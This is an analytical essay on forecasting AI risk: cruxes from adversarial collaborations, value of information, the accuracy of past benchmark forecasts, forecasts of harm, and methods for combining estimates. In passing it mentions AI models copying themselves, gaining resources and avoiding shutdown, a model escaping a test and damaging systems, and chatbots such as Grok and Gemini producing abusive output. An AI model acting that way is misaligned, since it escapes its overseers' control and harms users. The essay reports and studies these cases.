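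That calculation is encouraging for published facts. But someone inside an AI company may know test results that she can't disclose and outsiders have almost no way to find. If each team member had a 0.1% chance of finding them, the whole team would miss them 95% of the time. Anyone who finds the information must also persuade enough teammates to move the median. People who disagree about AI have often read the same arguments but weigh them differently, and a larger team doesn't remove that disagreement.

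Cheating and laziness seem easier to handle. Two friends on different teams could agree on a number and skip the research. To discourage this, Karger and colleagues suggest keeping team membership anonymous, using more than two teams, and having outside judges rate forecasters' reasons. Organizers could also measure the distance between forecasts as a ratio, because squared differences between small probabilities are tiny. A superforecaster who says 0.38% when the other team's median is 3% has a squared error of only 0.0007, which gives them little incentive to spend a week reducing it.

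### Events that come sooner

Researchers can also replace the distant outcome with a crux, a near-term question whose answer would change someone's estimate of the long-run risk. They can publicly score forecasts on a crux within a few years, and its answer should narrow the disagreement between forecasters.

An ideal crux would account for a whole disagreement. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, give an example in which one person puts the risk of human extinction from AI at 1% and another puts it at 40%. Both think the risk is 90% if AI causes explosive economic growth by 2030 and below 1% if it doesn't. They disagree only about the chance of such growth, which the first puts at 1% and the second at 44%. By 2031 they would have almost the same estimate.

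Rosenberg and colleagues looked for cruxes like this in the 22-person study of concerned and skeptical participants, which ran in April and May 2023. The study was an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree. Nine of the 11 skeptics were superforecasters. Over eight weeks, the median skeptic put in 80 hours and the median concerned participant 31. Participants debated online and in pairs on video calls, where they had to summarize each other's views. Together with the organizers, they produced about 250 ideas for cruxes, and everyone made quick forecasts on the 33 most promising.

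The skeptics' median estimate for an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. The debate accounted for little of this small convergence. Of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates, three said they did so because governments and the public had begun to take AI risk more seriously.

The table shows four of the cruxes, all with 2030 deadlines. For each group, it gives the median chance of a yes and the median risk of catastrophe after a yes and after a no. METR, then called ARC Evals, tests AI models for dangerous capabilities. Alignment researchers try to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend.

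| Crux | Chance of yes: concerned / skeptics | Concerned group's risk: yes / no | Skeptics' risk: yes / no |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR or a similar group finds that AI models can copy themselves, gain resources and avoid shutdown | 25% / 1% | 25% / 22.8% | 1% / 0.10% |
| The XPT's median superforecaster puts AI extinction at 5% or more | 30% / 5% | 28% / 16.7% | 1% / 0.02% |
| Three of five named alignment researchers say they have halved their estimates | 20% / 3% | 6% / 32.4% | 0.10% / 0.10% |
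| The US requires testing of AI systems before deployment | 80% / 10% | 21% / 21% | 0.10% / 0.10% |

### One crux through Bayes' rule

Bayes' rule determines how much an answer should change someone's estimate. On the METR crux, a skeptic whose views match the medians sees a 1% chance of a yes, which would put her estimate of the risk at 1%, and a 99% chance of a no, which would put it at 0.10%. Her estimate today must be the weighted average, 0.01 × 1% + 0.99 × 0.10%, or 0.109%.

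These numbers imply that she thinks the finding is about 9.3 times as likely if a catastrophe is coming as if none is. The chance of the finding is (0.01 × 0.01)/0.00109, or 9.2%, if a catastrophe is coming, and (0.01 × 0.99)/0.99891, or 0.99%, if none is. Her odds of catastrophe today are 1 to 916, and a yes multiplies them by 9.3, which makes them 1 to 99, or a probability of 1%. A no lowers her estimate only from 0.109% to 0.10%, because it is almost as likely if a catastrophe is coming (90.8%) as if none is (99.0%).

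The same calculation for the concerned group's medians gives a factor of only 1.1, which raises an estimate of 23.3% to 25%. This group already expects AI systems to develop such abilities, so seeing them appear would change its estimate little. After a yes, the concerned group's estimate would be 25 times the skeptical group's, instead of about 214 times. In percentage points, the gap would grow slightly, from 23.2 to 24. Whether a crux narrows a disagreement can therefore depend on whether one measures it as a ratio or in percentage points.

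Group medians hide larger movements by individuals, so Rosenberg and colleagues also paired each skeptic with each concerned participant. This crux, one of the best the project found, was expected to narrow the median pair's gap from 22.7 to 21.48 points, or about 5%.

Part of the reason for such a low figure is mathematical. A person's estimate today has to equal the average of the estimates she might hold later, weighted by their probabilities. A skeptic at 0.12% can therefore give at most a 0.6% chance to ever reaching the concerned group's 20%. If she gave it a 2% chance, that possibility alone would contribute 0.4% to her estimate, which is already more than 0.12%. The limit is much looser in the other direction. Someone at 20% could consistently give an 80% chance to coming down to 0.12%, but nobody in the project found a question with a 2030 deadline that would bring the concerned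 group down that far.

### Measuring how much a question would teach

The project ranked cruxes by value of information, which is how much a person expects learning the answer to improve her forecast of the long-run outcome. Measured with the logarithmic score, it is her expected score now minus her expected score after learning the answer. Suppose she puts the risk at 20%, which gives an honest report an expected score of 0.500. She thinks a crux has a 35% chance of resolving as yes. A yes would move her forecast to 28%, and a no would move it to 15.7%. Her expected score after learning the answer is 0.490. The crux's value of information is therefore 0.010, about 2% of what she would gain from learning the final outcome.

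By this measure, the best 2030 crux for each group was whether people who share its outlook would change their minds. This makes sense if trusted colleagues would change their minds only in response to important news. But the crux has the same weakness as peer-based scores, because a group's opinions can drift without any news. Some of the most argued-about questions had no value for the median member of either group, including whether US economic growth would average 4% or more until 2030.

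McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024), in *Conditional Trees*, tried to find better cruxes by interviewing 21 experts and three superforecasters for about an hour each. Interviewees estimated the chance of extinction caused by AI by 2100, then named an event, typically by 2030, that they thought had at least a 10% chance of happening and would substantially change their estimate. They then assumed that event had happened and named another by a later date, and so on. The result is a conditional tree, a diagram of events that shows how much each one raises or lowers the estimated risk. The researchers turned the answers into 75 forecast questions and asked eight superforecasters to judge them.

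They then compared 13 of these questions with ten of the most popular AI questions on two forecasting platforms. Nine of the 13 had a higher value of information than all ten popular questions. Among questions with 2030 deadlines, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative (p = 0.025). For later deadlines they were eleven times as informative, but the difference was not statistically significant. One of the best 2030 questions asked whether AI systems would deprive many people of something basic, for example by freezing the assets of at least 1% of a country's population for over a year. Its value of information was 3.55% of the maximum, compared with 0.28% for the best question from the platforms.

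The comparison is a little unfair to the platforms, because their users choose questions for many reasons besides extinction. There were also only eight judges, all relatively skeptical superforecasters. But the result suggests that popularity is a poor way to choose questions about AI risk. It also confirms that single cruxes are weak, since even the top-ranked question, about large-scale deaths caused by AI by 2050, was worth only 6.34%.

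### Will people change their minds as they predicted?

Every value-of-information figure depends on people predicting their own future opinions, and these predictions seem unstable. Rosenberg and colleagues asked about the METR crux twice in almost the same words, first allowing ten minutes and later about an hour. The median risk that skeptics expected to assign after a yes rose from 0.25% to 1%, and the concerned group's estimated probability of a yes fell from 40% to 25%. Small differences in the ranking of cruxes mean little if an hour's thought can change an answer fourfold.

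People may also imagine different events when they read the same question. If they are asked to assume that an AI system resists being shut down, a concerned participant might picture it defying a powerful government, while a skeptic might picture a minor lab incident that barely meets the question's criteria. Both could then see the question resolve as yes and keep their old estimates, because what happened didn't quite match what either had pictured. Asking people in advance which kinds of qualifying events would change their estimates, and by how much, would make it harder for them to dismiss the result this way.

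One also can't add up the effects of the cruxes. Ten questions that each close 5% of a gap wouldn't together close half of it if they all depend on the speed of AI progress. Forecasting Research Institute staff acknowledge that they didn't measure how the questions are related, so they can't tell what participants would believe after several surprises.

The institute expects most of the adversarial collaboration's questions to resolve in 2030, when McCaslin and colleagues want to check whether forecasters revise their estimates as they said they would. The METR crux requires the evaluators to conclude that models can do all three things "in the wild", so a test in which a model only copied itself would not settle it.

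The answers will also show which group forecast the near future better, but the questions that show this best may be useless as cruxes. For example, the concerned group gave an 80% chance that the US would require tests before deployment and the skeptics gave 10%, but neither group's median risk estimate would change with the answer. A yes would favor the concerned group's forecast by a factor of 8, and a no would favor the skeptics' by a factor of 4.5. How much such a result should count toward the estimates for 2100 is an open question.

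Before 2030, questions like the one about testing can resolve only as yes. The concerned group gave the higher probability on most of the cruxes, so a tally of those that resolve early will make that group look more accurate than it is.

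## How accurate have forecasts about AI been?

Forecasters have mostly expected AI to improve more slowly than it did. Their errors were large in 2021 and 2022 but much smaller in a survey about 2025, whose participants already expected fast progress. Hardly any forecasts of harm from AI have resolved, so most of the record concerns test scores and company revenue.

### The XPT's resolved questions

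In September 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute reported on the 38 XPT questions that had resolved. Participants had answered them in 2022, before the release of ChatGPT. Four of the questions were about AI, and three of those were about scores on benchmarks, standard tests for comparing AI systems. The table gives the probability that each group had assigned to what happened.

| Result | Superforecasters | Experts | Factor favoring the experts |
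|---|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% | 2.3 |
| Score on MMLU (multiple-choice questions on many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% | 3.5 |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% | 2.2 |
| Gold-level performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% | 3.7 |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% | |

The results surprised both groups, but especially the superforecasters, who had given the olympiad result a 2.3% chance and whose median date for it was 2035. The experts did better on all four questions, but a forecaster who gave a 25% chance to an event that happened still thought it was three times as likely not to happen.

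If the four results were independent, the product of their factors would favor the experts by about 65 to 1. But better language models raise scores on all of these tests, so a group that underestimated the general speed of progress would get all four wrong. If that one error explains all four results, the evidence favors the experts by only 2 or 4 to 1.

Both groups expected too much progress in climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 and the experts' was $3.50. Machines captured 10,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, compared with median forecasts of 320,000 tonnes from the superforecasters and 600,000 from the experts. The experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters in both fields, which made them more accurate about AI and less accurate about climate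 technology. This makes it harder to credit the AI experts' better results to special knowledge, since they may have shared a general optimism about technology that happened to be right about AI.

Over all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts answering in their own fields were about equally accurate. The best and worst groups were 0.18 standard deviations apart, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Superforecasters and experts both did far better than a sample of educated members of the public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant.

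Individual participants did not beat two simple formulas, one that assumes nothing will change and one that extends the current trend. Group medians did better but did not beat the trend formula either. The institute attributes this to the many questions about unlikely events, which didn't happen, or slow-moving quantities, which continued on their trends. An average over all 38 questions therefore partly rewards people for expecting little to happen. Assuming no change would have done badly on the AI benchmarks, because scores rose even more than the participants expected.

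### Earlier contests and surveys

Experienced forecasters had already underestimated AI progress before the XPT. In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning professor, ran a contest in which people forecast future AI scores on benchmarks including MATH and MMLU. According to Sarma and colleagues, the actual scores fell at the far upper end of what experts and superforecasters had thought possible. The superforecasters, who worked through the company Hypermind, were the furthest off, while Steinhardt and the Metaculus crowd were the best calibrated. By the second year, machine learning researchers' forecasts had improved, but the superforecasters' forecasts were still too low.

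*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) cites these contests as examples of AI consistently surprising experts for more than a decade. It also reports that experts underestimated progress more than the forecasters did. That may refer to the first year, before the researchers improved.

At least one older survey does not fit the pattern. In 2016 Katja Grace asked 352 AI researchers when machines would reach various milestones, such as writing a high school history essay. Several years later, Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* found the forecasts astonishingly good. Only one outcome fell outside the researchers' 90% intervals. They had been 90% sure that AI would have beaten humans at the video game Angry Birds by then, and it hadn't. But when AI Impacts surveyed researchers again in mid-2022, a few months before ChatGPT, they expected too little progress, according to *The AI Risk Spectrum*.

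### Forecasts for 2025

Participants in a later survey came much closer. Around the end of 2024, AI Digest, a website about AI progress, invited people to forecast several indicators for the end of 2025, and 421 took part. Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks trends in AI, analyzed their answers. Participants could also give a range they were 80% sure would contain the outcome, and the last column shows how many of these ranges did.

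| Indicator | Starting value | Median forecast | Outcome | Ranges containing the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research tasks; human experts score 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 87% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing problems in real software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% | 87% |
| Cybench (hacking competition tasks) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 70% |
| OSWorld (simple tasks on a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 86% |
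| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics problems) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% | 77% |
| Combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 58% |
| Americans naming computers or technology as the country's most important problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% | 73% |

On the five benchmarks, about 81% of the ranges contained the outcome, close to the 80% that good calibration requires. Nearly 700 ranges covered only five outcomes, so some of this agreement could be luck.

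The almost perfect median forecast for FrontierMath also came from two errors that canceled out. While the survey was open, OpenAI announced o3, which raised the best score from 2% to about 24%. The median of forecasts made before the announcement was about 30% too low, and the median of those made afterward was about 10% too high.

Among the benchmarks, forecasts were furthest off on Cybench. Some participants reasoned that AI companies would avoid publishing high scores on a hacking test because such scores would bring scrutiny. Others noted that the tasks looked hard and did not extend the existing trend.

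Forecasts of revenue were even further off, and Epoch AI examined why. The survey's starting figure of $4.7 billion was out of date because OpenAI's part of it came from August 2024. The total at the end of that year was about $6.4 billion. Many participants expected revenue to double or triple, so a correct starting figure would have raised their forecasts to $19.2 billion at most. Revenue grew about 4.8-fold, so the old figure explains only a small part of the error, and most of it came from underestimating growth.

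AI Digest recruited these participants mainly through its newsletter and posts on X, and they were an unusual group. Half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2030, and three-quarters saw more than a 10% chance that such machines would lead to an outcome as bad as human extinction. Their results are good evidence that people with aggressive expectations were about right on benchmarks in 2025, but little evidence of how a typical economist or superforecaster would have done. Yet even this group expected only about half the revenue that the companies were earning by the end of the year.

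### A scenario that ran too fast

*AI 2027*, published in April 2025, is a detailed story in which AI systems take over AI research and reach superintelligence during 2027. The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) checked the group's own predictions for 2025 and found that progress on the measurable ones ran at about 65% of the predicted speed. At that rate, a year of progress in the story takes about 18 months in reality.

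The worst miss was on SWE-bench Verified. In the scenario, the best score rose from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the actual best score reached only 74.5%. OpenAI reached a valuation of $500 billion in October instead of June, as predicted in the scenario. Its annualized revenue was about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion.

The 65% figure is an average over categories. Averaging over individual predictions gives 75%, and their median is 84%. The authors preferred the lower figure because seven of the 15 predictions were about computing power, which they consider less informative than capabilities. One important measure is the length of coding task that AI can complete with 80% success. Progress on it was 104% of the pace predicted by the model as the authors intended it, but 66% of the pace shown in the graph they originally published, which contained an error.

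The authors graded their own predictions, although they published a spreadsheet of every prediction so that others could check. A scenario also gives no probabilities, so no scoring rule applies to it. The AI Futures Project's staff did give numerical forecasts in the AI Digest survey, and they did well. The project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* lists three who placed 10th, 16th and 41st out of 413. They did worst on questions about SWE-bench Verified and RE-Bench, where they again expected more progress than occurred.

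### Forecasts that events have overtaken

The Forecasting Research Institute surveys AI scientists, industry leaders, policy researchers, economists and superforecasters every month for its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). Most of the panel's questions are still open, but some forecasts already look too low.

In late 2025 the panelists forecast the best score on the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark. The median expert expected 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% after the survey closed, so the correct answer for 2026 will be at least 33%.

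A reader replied that this score came from only 15 problems, of which GPT-5.2 had solved five. The four best models before it had each solved one, and together they had solved three different problems. With so few problems, five out of 15 is statistically compatible with a true success rate from about 12% to 62%. The forecast of 14% was too low for the question as written, but the result is only weak evidence that the experts misjudged the underlying ability by four or five years.

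METR's time horizon is also close to passing the panel's forecast. The horizon is the length of software task that a model can complete at a given success rate, measured by the time a human expert needs. At 80% success, the longest horizon was 1.5 hours when the Forecasting Research Institute opened its survey on April 20, 2026. Experts expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year, superforecasters 3.5 and the public 3. On May 8, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, according to the institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). The experts' median will prove too high only if the record rises by less than 10% in the remaining seven and a half months.

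### Ranges that are too narrow

Forecasters can be overconfident without leaning towards fast or slow progress. In *You should forecast the future of AI* (2024), Nicholas Carlini asked readers of his website about 30 questions on AI in 2027 and 2030. Half were yes/no questions. For the rest, such as how AI would rank in a programming contest, readers gave a range they were 90% sure would contain the answer.

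Carlini (2025), in *AI forecasting retrospective*, showed before any of the outcomes were known that these ranges were too narrow. On the question about the programming contest, no possible answer lay in more than half of the readers' ranges, so at most half of the readers could be right. Yet all had claimed 90% confidence, and any of them could have answered "0 to 100". Carlini found similar overconfidence on every question, both among readers who expected AI to transform the economy and among those who thought it was a fad.

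AI Digest's participants did not have this problem on benchmarks. They were forecasting about one year ahead instead of two to five, and most skipped the optional ranges, so those who gave them may have been more careful. But their ranges for revenue were much too narrow.

A forecast can't be tested for overconfidence unless it includes a probability. The State of AI Report (2026), an annual review, has graded 69 of its own predictions from 2018 to 2025, counting 33 as hits, 13 as partly right and 23 as misses. This 48% hit rate would indicate excellent calibration if the forecasters had thought each prediction about 50% likely, but poor calibration if they had thought each 90% likely.

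The authors say they were wrong about timing more often than about direction. For example, in 2018 they predicted that access to Taiwanese and South Korean chipmakers would become an explicit part of the US-China trade war within a year, but this didn't happen until 2022. Forecasts about benchmarks usually err the other way, by expecting progress too late. The authors' record is worst on geopolitics and investment, where progress depends on governments and dealmakers.

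### Accuracy and beliefs about long-run risk

The Forecasting Research Institute compared XPT participants' accuracy on the resolved questions with their risk estimates for 2100. For every risk it examined, the correlation was close to zero and not statistically significant, so accuracy on those questions is not a reason to favor either the low or the high estimates of extinction risk.

The XPT found no correlation between forecasters' accuracy and their estimates of AI risk, so its results don't show that good forecasters are more or less worried about AI. But they are also only weak evidence that accuracy and risk estimates are unrelated. Scores based on 38 questions depend partly on luck, which makes a real correlation look smaller. If luck caused half of the variation in scores, a true correlation of 0.3 would appear as 0.3 × √0.5, or about 0.21. The XPT had roughly 110 participants after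 dropouts, so a correlation near zero has a 95% margin of error of about 0.19 in either direction. The tournament could easily have missed a modest relationship.

The accuracy scores also cover subjects that have little to do with AI, such as hydrogen prices. The experts, who gave the higher estimates of extinction risk from AI, did better on the four AI questions. This supports their view that AI would advance quickly, but none of those questions tested whether advanced AI would kill people.

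The AI Digest survey shows a similar pattern for beliefs about timing. Participants who expected human-level machines by 2030 averaged −0.014 on the benchmark questions, and those who expected them later averaged +0.059, where higher is better. The difference is tiny on a leaderboard that ran from about −6 to 2, and it was not statistically significant (p = 0.39). One reason may be that, as Epoch AI points out, someone can expect benchmark scores to rise quickly and still think human-level AI is decades away, because benchmark tasks are much tidier than real work.

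The XPT did find that participants who were best at predicting other participants' views gave lower estimates of risk, as the Forecasting Research Institute reported when it announced the tournament's results. Organizers who had used that skill to decide whom to believe would have favored the less worried forecasters, even though actual outcomes gave no reason to favor them. People with low estimates may have found the typical view easier to predict because it was close to their own.

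### Forecasts of harm

Resolved questions about harm are rare. In May 2023 two Metaculus users, dschwarz and will_aldred, posted one on whether, before 2025, an AI cyberattack would be widely blamed for damage to infrastructure costing a G20 country more than $1 billion. The question's 84 forecasters gave this a 1% chance, and the question resolved as no. That is a good forecast by any scoring rule, but we learn very little from it, because someone who said 1% gave the actual outcome only 1.1 times the probability that someone who said 10% did.

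The AI Digest survey included questions about capability that could be mistaken for questions about harm. OpenAI rates its models' potential to cause severe harm in several areas, and participants forecast whether these ratings would rise during 2025.

| Area | Change in rating | Median probability | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | Low to medium | 60% | Yes |
| Model autonomy | Low to medium | 65% | Yes |
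| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Medium to high | 30% | Yes |
| Persuasion | Medium to high | 40% | None, because OpenAI dropped the category |

The median forecasts add up to about 1.6 expected increases across the three areas that resolved, but all three increased. Their average Brier score is 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 from forecasting 50% each time. The main error was about weapons. Many participants doubted that a model could design a truly new threat, and Epoch AI thinks they were right. But the rating would also rise if a model gave meaningful help to people with only basic training, and participants underestimated the chance of that. A higher rating records OpenAI's judgment of what a model could help someone do, so the question can resolve as yes without anyone being hurt.

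*AI 2027* also predicted that no AI misbehavior in 2025 would be as extreme as the incidents of 2023 and 2024, when Microsoft's Bing chatbot behaved erratically under the name Sydney and Google's Gemini told a user to die. The prediction excluded behavior that users provoked. In July 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok called itself "MechaHitler", partly because of users' prompts and partly on its own. The forecasters list this as a possible counterexample but have not decided how to grade the prediction.

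Several open questions concern larger harms. Metaculus' *Before 2032, will we see an event precipitated by AI malfunction* sets the threshold at 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage. Its forecasters gave this a 75% chance in early 2025 and later raised it to 80%. Metaculus' forecast for 1,000 deaths or $200 billion rose from 25% to 40%, though only about 40 people had answered. On Manifold, where people bet with play money, the market *Will AI cause an incident resulting in $1b of losses* implied a 71% chance by the end of 2030 at a time when it implied 15% for 2025. As with the cruxes for 2030, the first results will tend to make whoever gave the higher numbers look more accurate than they are.

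Experts and superforecasters also expect serious harm eventually. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert gave a 62% chance that AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050, and the median superforecaster gave 70%. Both groups gave a 25% chance that such an event, if it happens, will come by 2031. The median expert's forecast therefore implies about a 15% chance of one by 2031, so five years without one would be only weak evidence against the forecast.

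Escapes from human control are even harder to score. *Will there be an AI loss of control*, a Manifold question that was still open in May 2026, requires at least $100 million in damage by the end of 2026 and excludes misuse by people. If a model broke out of a test and did $10 million of damage to a company's computers, the question would resolve as no. A near miss like this has already happened with a LEAP question. LEAP's panelists gave a 50% chance that the US, UK or EU would restrict the initial release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. On June 12, 2026, two days after that survey closed, the US government suspended foreigners' access to two Anthropic models. The institute did not count this because the models were already public.

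### From capability to risk

Whether forecasts of AI progress were too low or too high has depended largely on who made them. Superforecasters were far too low on benchmarks, and the XPT's experts were too low by a smaller margin. AI Digest's participants were about right, and *AI 2027* overestimated progress. Revenue grew faster than any of them predicted, while public concern rose less than AI Digest's participants expected. Raising every forecast of AI progress would have made the superforecasters' forecasts more accurate and those in *AI 2027* less accurate.

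Forecasters have also begun to raise their expectations for AI. Between mid-2025 and spring 2026, LEAP's superforecasters raised their average forecast of AI's technological importance in 2040 from 7.50 to 7.89 on a ten-point scale, where electricity is an 8 and agriculture a 9. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06.

*The AI Risk Spectrum* argues that underestimating progress is itself dangerous, because companies and governments then prepare too late. LEAP's panelists gave a similar reason for expecting faster progress to raise the risk. This is plausible, but the size of the effect depends on how likely a catastrophe is once AI is very capable, which benchmark forecasts don't test.

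LEAP's medians show how much a capability error could matter. The median expert put the chance of an AI catastrophe that kills more than 10% of humanity by 2100 at 2% if progress up to 2030 is slow and 10% if it is rapid. Suppose someone with these views gives rapid progress a 20% chance and, for simplicity, slow progress the other 80%. Her overall estimate is

0.2 × 10% + 0.8 × 2% = 3.6%.

If new benchmark results convince her that rapid progress is 50% likely, her estimate rises to 6%. If she were certain of rapid progress, her estimate would rise to only 10%, less than three times her original estimate.

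By the same reasoning, the XPT's superforecasters could accept that they were wrong about when AGI will arrive and still disagree with the experts about the risk. In the follow-up survey, assuming that AGI arrives by 2070 more than quadrupled the superforecasters' median probability of extinction from AI, to 1%, while the experts' median rose to 6%. Most of the disagreement between the groups is about what very capable AI would do and whether people could stop it.

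Progress without catastrophe can lower an estimate of AI risk. Someone who believed in 2022 that any system able to win olympiad gold would soon cause mass deaths should now be less confident. But most people who worry about extinction fear much more capable systems, so a few years without mass deaths give them little reason to change their minds.

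## How should conflicting estimates be combined?

A regulator who wants a single number for AI risk has to combine estimates that disagree, and the method can matter more than any one forecaster's answer. Suppose five people put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 0.01%, 0.1%, 1%, 10% and 50%. The median, or middle answer, is 1%. The mean, which adds the answers and divides by five, is 12.2%. The geometric mean of odds gives about 1.0%. To calculate it, one converts each probability *p* into odds, *p*/(1 − *p*), multiplies the five odds together, takes the fifth root and converts the result back into a probability. Averaging the logarithms of the odds, or log-odds, and converting back gives the same answer.

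The median and the geometric mean agree here only because each estimate is roughly ten times the one before. The table shows what happens if one forecaster changes their estimate.

| Change | Median | Mean | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 12.2% | 1.0% |
| Lowest answer falls from 0.01% to 0.0001% | 1% | 12.2% | 0.4% |
| Middle answer rises from 1% to 5% | 5% | 13.0% | 1.4% |
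| Highest answer rises from 50% to 90% | 1% | 20.2% | 1.6% |

The mean depends mostly on the highest answers, and the 50% answer contributes 10 of its 12.2 percentage points. The geometric mean responds to ratios, so very low answers count as much as very high ones, and a single answer of zero makes the result zero.

Real crowds produce gaps this large. In October 2024, the Metaculus question *Five years after AGI, will humans be extinct?* had 70 forecasters, with a median of 1.0% and a mean of 13.2%. At least half of the answers were 1% or lower, so the rest must have averaged 25% or more. A journalist could truthfully report either the median or the mean as the crowd's view.

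### What each method assumes

The mean is correct if one of the five forecasters has the right model and nobody knows which. Each model then has a one-in-five chance of being right, so the overall chance of a catastrophe is a fifth of 0.01%, plus a fifth of 0.1%, and so on, which comes to 12.2%. *Average probabilities, not log odds* also argues for the mean, using a simpler case in which one expert says 10%, another says 1%, and the reader has no idea whom to trust. The mean in that case is 5.5%, and the geometric mean of odds is 3.2%.

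Expected-loss calculations can treat forecasters as rival models in the same way. Suppose a catastrophe would cost $10 trillion, and a precaution costing $500 billion would certainly prevent it. Each model's expected loss is its probability times $10 trillion. The average over the five models is 12.2% of $10 trillion, or about $1.2 trillion, so the precaution is worth buying. With the median of 1%, the expected loss would be only $100 billion, and the regulator would reject the precaution. If the lowest forecaster switched to one in a trillion, the mean would hardly change, which seems right because the other four models might still be correct. The weakness of this method is that it assumes every model deserves a fifth of the weight, so a person who says 50% without much thought adds ten points to the result.

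The weights also have to change as evidence comes in. Suppose two equally credible models put the annual chance of a catastrophe at 10% and 0.1%. The mean for the first year is 5.05%, and applying that figure every year would imply an average wait of about 20 years. But the models separately imply average waits of 10 and 1,000 years, which have a mean of 505 years. The two answers differ because each year without a catastrophe is evidence against the 10% model. After 20 such years, that model's weight falls to 11%, and the mean risk for the next year is about 1.2%.

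The geometric mean of odds suits forecasters who have each weighed all the considerations they know of. It mainly appeals because it handles new evidence consistently. If a discovery doubles everyone's odds, the combined odds double too. This isn't true of the arithmetic mean of probabilities. When the five forecasters double their odds, their mean probability rises to 17.4%, but doubling the odds of the original mean gives 21.8%, so the result depends on whether one combines the forecasts before or after the discovery.

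The mean has the advantage that its results add up, unlike the XPT's medians. According to Hadshar, the superforecasters' medians for extinction by 2100 were 0.38% from AI, 0.074% from nuclear weapons, 0.012% from pathogens and 0.0043% from causes outside human control. These sum to 0.47%, but the median for extinction from any cause, asked separately, was 1%. Dangers missing from the list may explain some of the gap, but medians, like geometric means of odds, can fail to add up even when every forecaster is consistent. If three people each give 3% to a different danger and zero to the rest, the median for every danger is zero and the median for the total is 3%.

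No method has every desirable property. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* cites proofs that only a weighted mean both preserves unanimous forecasts and bases the combined probability of an event solely on the forecasts for that event. The proofs also show that such a mean can't handle new evidence consistently. The median is easiest to defend as a description of a typical answer, or when some answers may be careless or dishonest. But because extreme answers have little effect on it, it also discards what a well-informed outlier knows.

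### Extremizing

All three methods give a result between the lowest and the highest answer, but the right answer can lie outside that range. *Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity* (Satopää, Pemantle and Ungar, 2014) gives the example of a basket holding a fair coin and a coin with two heads. Someone draws one at random, and two forecasters each see it land heads once. Each should say there is a 2/3 chance that it is the two-headed coin. If they watched the same toss, the combined forecast should also be 2/3. If they watched different tosses, the coin has landed heads twice, and the combined forecast should be 4/5. Both forecasters say 2/3 in either case, so their forecasts alone don't show which combined forecast is right.

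Extremizing allows for information that forecasters did not share by moving the combined forecast further from 50%. It multiplies the log-odds by a factor *a* greater than 1:

ln[*t*/(1 − *t*)] = *a* × ln[*p*/(1 − *p*)],

where *p* is the combined forecast and *t* is the extremized one. This amounts to raising the odds to the power *a*. In the coin example, a factor of 2 turns odds of 2 to 1 into 4 to 1, the right answer for different tosses. For a single shared toss the right factor is 1, which changes nothing.

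*Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme* (Baron, Mellers and colleagues, 2014) explains why ordinary averages of forecasts tend to be too close to 50%. Random error pulls the mean towards 50%, because a forecaster who should say 95% can be at most 5 points too high but up to 95 points too low. The median largely avoids this problem. Forecasters also keep their estimates closer to 50% because they know they are missing information. That is sensible for each of them, but a group whose members know different things can justifiably be more confident than any one member.

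Researchers tested extremizing on about 80 two-option questions from the first year of IARPA's geopolitical tournament. For each group of forecasters, they looked for the extremizing factor that gave the best Brier score.

| Forecasters | Combined by | Best factor | Brier score before | Brier score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-rated experts | Mean | 2.43 | 0.187 | 0.148 |
| Self-rated experts | Median | 1.78 | 0.176 | 0.160 |
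| Others | Mean | 3.08 | 0.196 | 0.139 |
| Others | Median | 2.34 | 0.184 | 0.153 |

The improvements are large, and people who thought they knew more needed less correction, which fits the explanation. But Baron and colleagues chose the factors after the outcomes were known, which makes the results look better than they should. They also left out a question that seemed misleading and on which the average forecast was on the wrong side of 50%, and extremizing makes such forecasts worse. In later work they found cases where the best factor was below 1, presumably because the forecasts were already too extreme. Lichtendahl, Grushka-Cockayne and colleagues (2017), in *Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts*, likewise conclude from a formal model that the best combined forecast is not always more extreme than the average.

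Results from Metaculus are mixed. In an Effective Altruism Forum post analyzing 899 resolved questions, a factor of 1.55 improved the geometric mean's logarithmic score from 0.370 to 0.350 (lower is better). Another user who had studied the site's data attributed such gains to underconfidence among its early forecasters, and found almost no benefit over the most recent 200 or so questions.

Extremizing is much riskier for small probabilities. With the lowest factor in the table, 1.78, a combined forecast of 1% becomes about 1 in 3,600. With the highest, 3.08, it becomes 1 in 1.4 million. No questions about AI extinction have resolved, so forecasters can't use past results to choose a factor. They have also read many of the same arguments, and often each other's numbers, which weakens the case for extremizing because their forecasts rely on much of the same information.

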